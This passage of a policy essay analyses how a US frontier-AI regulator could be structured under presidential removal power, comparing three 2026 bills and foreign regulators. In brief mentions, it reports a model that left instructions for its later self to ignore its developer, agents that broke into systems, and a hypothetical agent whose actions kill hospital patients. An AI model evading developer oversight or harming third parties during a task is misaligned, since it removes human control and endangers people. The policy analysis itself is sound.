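The decision leaves more room for a body that only investigates. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot fire him. A similar office could test frontier models and publish the results. It would provide what Musk calls insight and leave oversight to others. The Court did not define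 the limits of executive power, so it is uncertain how far such an office could go in forcing a developer to hand over a model.

### A president as the guardrail

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump posted that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026).

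Gadinis takes the post as a warning about any American AI agency. Since *Slaughter*, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He considers three proposals that look quite different: Sanders's cabinet department, Senator John Thune's proposed office with power to block a model, and the Treasury's version of FINRA. In each, final authority rests with a federal official whom the president can fire at will.

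He slightly overstates the ruling, since the Court left open the position of some specialised judges and of bodies without executive power. But he is right about any regulator that could block a model. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both Altman and Sunstein cited as a precedent, among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warned that a business might survive one hostile agency, but the president can now direct many of them against it at once. Agencies still judge disputes in-house, he wrote, "but now the house is white". His concern applies particularly well to AI companies. A developer that resisted an AI regulator might soon face action from the FTC, the financial regulators and the Commerce Department.

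### What the remaining safeguards can do

A regulator could be led by several members with staggered terms. Sunstein wants five members because a group deliberates better and brings in more points of view. The FTC has five seats, seven-year terms and a limit of three members from one party. The National Law Review notes that after the firings the FTC had only two members, both from the president's party. Sotomayor points out that a president can defeat a rule on party balance by firing the other party's members, and can cut short any fixed term.

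A president can empty a commission more easily than refill it, because the Senate has to confirm replacements. After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, the board spent most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases. An empty AI commission would stop all new models if the law required approval for every release, but it would let everything through if models could go on sale unless the commission objected.

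Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it might still matter. Gorsuch's opinion offers some support for this, since it notes that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission were generally independent in practice even though the law never expressly protected them. However, Trump fired the FTC commissioners when a statute and a 90-year-old precedent forbade it. A president willing to do that is unlikely to feel bound by a promise, especially a predecessor's.

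Dedicated funding protects an agency from a hostile Congress, but not from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not have to approve its budget each year. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Fed that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter.

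**Binding decision standards.** A law can list the only grounds on which the regulator may block a model. Amodei's June proposal limits them to four risks, and he also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). How much this helps depends on how specific the standard is. Sunstein would generally have the commission weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules. But in the earlier calculation, the expected yearly loss from AI was about 170 times as large on the worried experts' estimates as on the sceptics', so an official who could choose between them could justify almost any decision. A standard such as "the model helped novices complete these laboratory tasks" leaves officials much less discretion, but it requires tests that scientists have barely begun to develop.

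Court review is the strongest protection left against a president who wants to punish a company, because judges serve for life and no president can fire them. But courts are slow. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and the government lifted them a week after a customer sued. Courts also protect companies better than they protect the public, which makes them a poor defence against capture. A developer can sue when the regulator wrongly blocks its model, but a citizen who fears a model will usually struggle to challenge an approval, because the harm is uncertain and has not happened yet.

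**State regulators.** The head of New York's new AI office answers to the governor, so *Slaughter* does not put that office under the president. If a federal regulator was lenient with a favoured company, a state could still demand the company's safety plan and accident reports. This safeguard depends on Congress setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, the "floor, not a ceiling" that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*. States would lose it if Congress preempted their laws, as OpenAI and the White House would like.

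State regulators can be more lenient than federal ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, compared federal and state supervisors who took turns inspecting the same banks. The federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state supervisors did. The researchers thought the states cared more about the local economy, and found no sign that the revolving door between regulators and banks was to blame. California has a similar reason to be lenient, since most of the leading American AI developers are based there. Having both federal and state regulators may be most useful, because a company would have to win over two regulators with different interests.

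None of these measures restores the independence that the FTC had before 2025. Specific standards and court review do most to stop a president from punishing a company. An AI law would need measures of both kinds, because undeserved approvals are best exposed by published test results and state enforcement.

### Political control as accountability

Roberts would object to treating presidential control as a threat. He wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Voters have no way to remove a commissioner whom the president cannot fire. He added that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more obedient to Congress.

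This argument is serious in the case of AI, because some of the regulator's decisions would not be technical. Experts can estimate how much a model would help a terrorist and how many medicines it might discover, but their expertise does not extend to how much of that danger the public should accept in return for the medicines. An elected politician has a better claim to decide that.

Political control can also break an industry's hold on its regulator. The president could remove members of the Civil Aeronautics Board only for cause, yet the board shielded existing airlines from competition for decades. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn, who favoured competition, as chairman, and Congress deregulated the airlines the next year.

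But elections are a limited check on a president, because each one covers hundreds of issues and a second-term president cannot run again. Voters also need to see what happened to hold him accountable, and the Trump administration kept its framework for vetting AI models secret. If an independent office published its test results before the president's appointee ruled on a model, the president could still overrule the testers, but voters would know he had.

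## How proposed and existing regulators are designed

All three frontier AI bills of December 2026 would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can fire at will. Each would also set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ mainly in who tests a model and what happens to one that the regulator has not yet judged.

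The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of each advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors and set no binding federal safety standards.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its text on December 2 only as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff announced his bill the next day in a release carried by the same service. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next one. The details will probably change, but any bill will have to settle the same few questions.

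### Which developers the law covers

American proposals usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later "substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The European Union applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10²⁵ operations, which the same data centre would reach in about three days.

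A developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross such a threshold. Counting modifications also closes a loophole. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later retrained it with another 3 × 10²⁵ would be covered, even though neither run reaches the threshold alone. What counts as a "substantial" modification matters a great deal to businesses that adapt other companies' models, whose treatment under Amodei's plan concerned David Sacks.

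Some proposals add a revenue test. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that it covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that some duties applied only above $500 million. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but it measures danger poorly. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build superhuman AI, had raised $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. The July bill's definition of a frontier developer had no revenue test and covered anyone who had started to train a large enough model.

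The law also has to define which accidents developers must report. The June draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" did not require actual harm, so it could include near misses. But unlike the state laws, it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the model that left instructions for its later self to ignore the developer's messages.

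### Where the regulator sits

The Commerce Department already has CAISI, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It exists by decision of the commerce secretary, not by statute, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains, so a later secretary could close it unless a law made it permanent.

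CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model. It tests American companies' models by agreement, and it can test any model with public weights without permission. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. This work is useful and shows that a small government office can measure some dangers, but CAISI has never had the job of deciding whether a company may sell its product.

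There are two reasons to doubt that an AI regulator belongs in the Commerce Department. First, the department's main purpose is to promote American business. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it in two because critics thought promotion had weakened safety. Second, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose scientists are used to working with companies, not punishing them. Engineers may speak less freely to an office that can fine their employer, although an office with legal powers would depend less on their goodwill.

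In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a new AI testing programme in the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a computing threshold to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has supercomputers, secure buildings and weapons scientists. These resources suit tests for biological or nuclear dangers better than tests for fraud.

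The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying a model. A developer that refused could be fined at least $1 million a day, but a bad result would not by itself keep a model off the market. The department would have about a year to recommend permanent rules to Congress, and the programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is close to Elon Musk's 2017 request that government learn about AI before regulating it.

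Sunstein prefers a separate commission. Besides having the five members and emergency powers described earlier, he suggests, the commission should report on the risks within 90 days of its creation, possibly with a classified version. It would require regular disclosures from companies, impose civil penalties that courts could review, and exchange information with similar bodies abroad. In some cases it might have to consult the secretaries of defense and state and the White House budget office. He leaves open two of the most important choices, whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it.

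### Money and testers

CAISI's $15 million a year would fund little of the work in any of these designs. The June draft would have given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Sexton considers that amount the minimum. If five developers each released four models a year, the larger budget would allow $5 million for each model and the current one $750,000, assuming CAISI spent nothing on research or on checking models already in use.

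The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave testing to licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff. OpenAI's proposed framework also assumed private assessors. In its analysis of that framework, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

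The number of developers could grow as training gets cheaper, and private auditors could then expand faster than a federal office.

Private auditors and government evaluators would both see valuable company secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk, the Washington Examiner reported. Government evaluators who work inside a company would see even more. They would have no clients to sell secrets to, as a dishonest auditor might, but they could take what they learned to their next employer.

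The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and normally moves them after seven years at most so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. An AI law could also rotate its on-site evaluators, probably with a shorter limit, because they would work beside people who earn several times more than the evaluators do and might offer them a job.

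### What happens when the regulator is late

Suppose a regulator can review 12 models a year and developers submit 20 a year. If every model needs approval, eight are still waiting at the end of the first year and 16 at the end of the second. If developers may go ahead once a deadline has passed, nobody waits past the deadline, but eight models a year go on sale without a review.

Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that such a check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release.

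The rule for late decisions also affects whether companies want the regulator to have enough money. Under licensing, companies lose sales when the regulator is short of staff, so they have a reason to ask Congress to increase its budget, much as drug companies accepted fees in return for faster reviews. Under a deadline, they can benefit from a weak regulator. This is an advantage of licensing, though the public also loses when a useful model waits a year for a decision.

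Emergency powers avoid the queue because the regulator uses them only on models it is already worried about. Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) that the House "kill switch" bill was a response to the Hugging Face attack. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's version as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Such a power is only useful if someone notices the danger, so it cannot replace routine testing.

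### Five designs side by side

The three bills compare with Sunstein's commission and the Hawley-Blumenthal programme as follows:

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Sunstein's commission | Hawley-Blumenthal programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it sits** | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Separate commission | Energy Department |
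| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside companies | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Undecided | The government programme |
| **Before release** | Model must meet government standards | Model needs approval | No binding federal standard | Licensing possible | Developer must take part in testing |
| **Who can stop a model** | The commerce secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government, if the model is dangerous | The commission, by emergency order | The department, if the developer avoids testing |
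| **Limits on pace** | Yes | No | No | Not proposed | No |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. They describe MONITOR as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. That is true of the power to hold a model back, but a statute would also give companies published rules.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Victims of a break-in like those by OpenAI's agents would then know whom to sue, and developers would have more reason to monitor their agents. Liability would not solve the problem of harm too large for the developer to pay for.

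CAISI's most unusual power would be to limit the pace of AI development. It could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, such as computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Growth in capabilities is hard to measure once benchmarks saturate. Computing power is easier to measure, but it doesn't capture improvements in training methods. If a company increases its computing power by a permitted 50 percent in a year and its training methods become twice as efficient, its effective computing power triples. CAISI would have to estimate the gain in efficiency to know how much its limit was slowing AI progress. The rule on human oversight looks easier to enforce, because evaluators inside a company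 can see whether people review the work or just click "approve".

### How the FRONTIER Act lost its preemption

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already drawn a good deal of criticism for the idea, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

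Seven weeks later, on July 23, Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, this version would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, and generally left the states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

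The revised version, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. Not all Republicans insist on preemption. Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

But preemption could easily return. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The White House asked for preemption in March, so it is one of the few things Democrats could offer in return for a regulator.

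### One model under three laws

Suppose each bill has become law and fully taken effect. A developer starts training a new model in January 2029, uses it inside the company from April and wants to release it in June. In July, someone asks an agent running on the model to compare hospital prices. The agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and two patients die.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be on site during training, from January to March, and CAISI might have limited how much computing power the company could add. Under the other two laws, the main checks would come later. The July version of FRONTIER let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, but officials would need some way to learn that a model still in training was dangerous.

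The SAFE AI Act requires tests before a company deploys a model, including internally. MONITOR requires approval only for release, so the developer could use the model in April to work on its successor while its licence application was still pending. If the greatest danger comes from AI that does AI research, a licence granted in June would come two months after that danger began.

If a model were due for release in June, evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would compare it with the government's standards, and the commerce secretary could block it. Under MONITOR, a private organisation would test the model and the regulator would have to approve it, so the release would be delayed if the regulator had not decided by June. Under FRONTIER, a private organisation would examine the model, but it would not have to meet any binding federal standard, and it would go on sale if officials did nothing.

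**The accident, July.** Suppose the developer learns of the deaths on July 10. All three bills leave stronger state laws in force, so New York's 72-hour limit would require a report by July 13. California would require one by July 25, or within a day if lives were still in imminent danger. The government could then order the model off the market under any of the three bills. The victims' families would have the clearest claim under the SAFE AI Act. Under the other two bills, they might have to prove that the developer had been careless.

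MONITOR's licence would come too late to prevent an accident during testing, like the Hugging Face attack. Only the SAFE AI Act would put officials close enough to see such an accident coming. Even they might not stop it, since OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs and did not act in time. An evaluator would need to understand such signs and be able to halt a test within hours.

### Eighteen months

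The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would start only 18 months later. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Amodei fears a swarm attack that could come by September 2027, a year before most of the act would apply.

A regulator needs time to hire evaluators, write standards and hear objections to them. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only a year after that. California moved much faster, with SB 53 taking effect about three months after the governor signed it. But SB 53 requires developers to publish plans and report accidents, which takes far less preparation than testing models against a federal standard.

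Congress could therefore stagger the dates. Incident reporting and evaluator access could begin within a few months, and binding standards could follow once CAISI had seen enough models to write sensible ones. The early reports and evaluations would also give the secretary some evidence for an emergency order. Otherwise, for a year and a half, the secretary could stop a dangerous model but would have to learn about it from its developer or a rival.

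### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the closest existing equivalent to these American designs. It is part of the European Commission's digital policy department and has no separate legal existence, so the Commission holds its formal powers. The commissioners who answer for its decisions also negotiate trade with Washington. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, so a large fine against OpenAI or Google would be a political as well as a technical decision.

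The EU AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). These measures can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the European market. Developers do not need approval before release. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

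Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum. That is only half the penalty needed to stop companies from skipping safety work in the invented two-company game, but it is large enough for shareholders to notice.

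A code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. They write a safety framework, test for severe risks and report serious accidents, within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among governments that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

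The Commission has put the Office's staff at more than 125. That is more than CAISI has, but many of them work on research funding, AI adoption and other policy, and AI safety began as one of five units. The AI Act required the code by May 2025, but the Commission published it in July, about three weeks before the duties began.

By early December, the Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge them. The Hugging Face attack came about three weeks before enforcement began, but earlier enforcement might not have made much difference, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Under the code, developers should also manage risks during development, but the SAFE AI Act would deal with that period more directly.

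Martino Lena thinks access alone will not be enough. Developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation settles the matter and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, so that the Office can see them without dictating them. This would help the Office compare companies that call their models safe after very different amounts of testing. The taxonomy would not establish how much testing is enough, which a regulator that can withdraw a model must eventually decide.

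Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, much as the SAFE AI Act would do with American officials. Most of those laboratories are in the United States, so the EU would have to get the companies' consent or threaten their European sales. It would probably also need the American government to at least tolerate the arrangement.

### Australia, Spain and China

In December 2025, the Australian government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and regulators and set aside earlier proposals for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. It added an AI Safety Institute with a budget of about A$30 million. In November 2026, after the Medicare breach, the government reversed its position and proposed an AI safety regulator (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

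One embarrassing breach is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, but it showed that no Australian agency was supervising OpenAI. A regulator could require foreign developers to report such breaches quickly as a condition of doing business in Australia, though it would struggle to inspect a test in California.

In 2023 Spain created the EU's first dedicated AI agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, which began work in 2024. It mainly supervises uses of AI, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Other EU countries can give the same work to existing bodies, and Germany chose its regulator of telecommunications and energy networks.

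Spain's agency has so far advised companies more than it has enforced rules. Spain ran a trial scheme in which the makers of 12 high-risk systems practised complying with the AI Act, and it published 16 guides based on the results. The guides may well help small companies, but they are little evidence of whether a dedicated agency enforces the rules better than Germany's network regulator would. Comparing the two countries could be useful in a few years.

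China has the most experience with something like licensing. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is not dedicated to AI, but since August 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The registration is officially a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator's agreement before releasing a chatbot to the public.

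The system caused some delay at first. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. Registrations then became routine, and the regulator had recorded 302 services by the end of 2024. Chinese companies have built some of the world's best openly available models. Requiring approval before release has therefore not prevented a competitive AI industry, though nobody knows how much faster the industry would have grown without it.

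China's tests are a poor model for detecting catastrophic risks. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. The standard covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, but its first category is content that violates "core socialist values", including anything that incites people to subvert the state. The regulator can apply that test fairly consistently because the government decides what the right answers are. The regulator also uses its power over releases to control what a chatbot may say about the government. An American licensing law would have to rule out that use explicitly.
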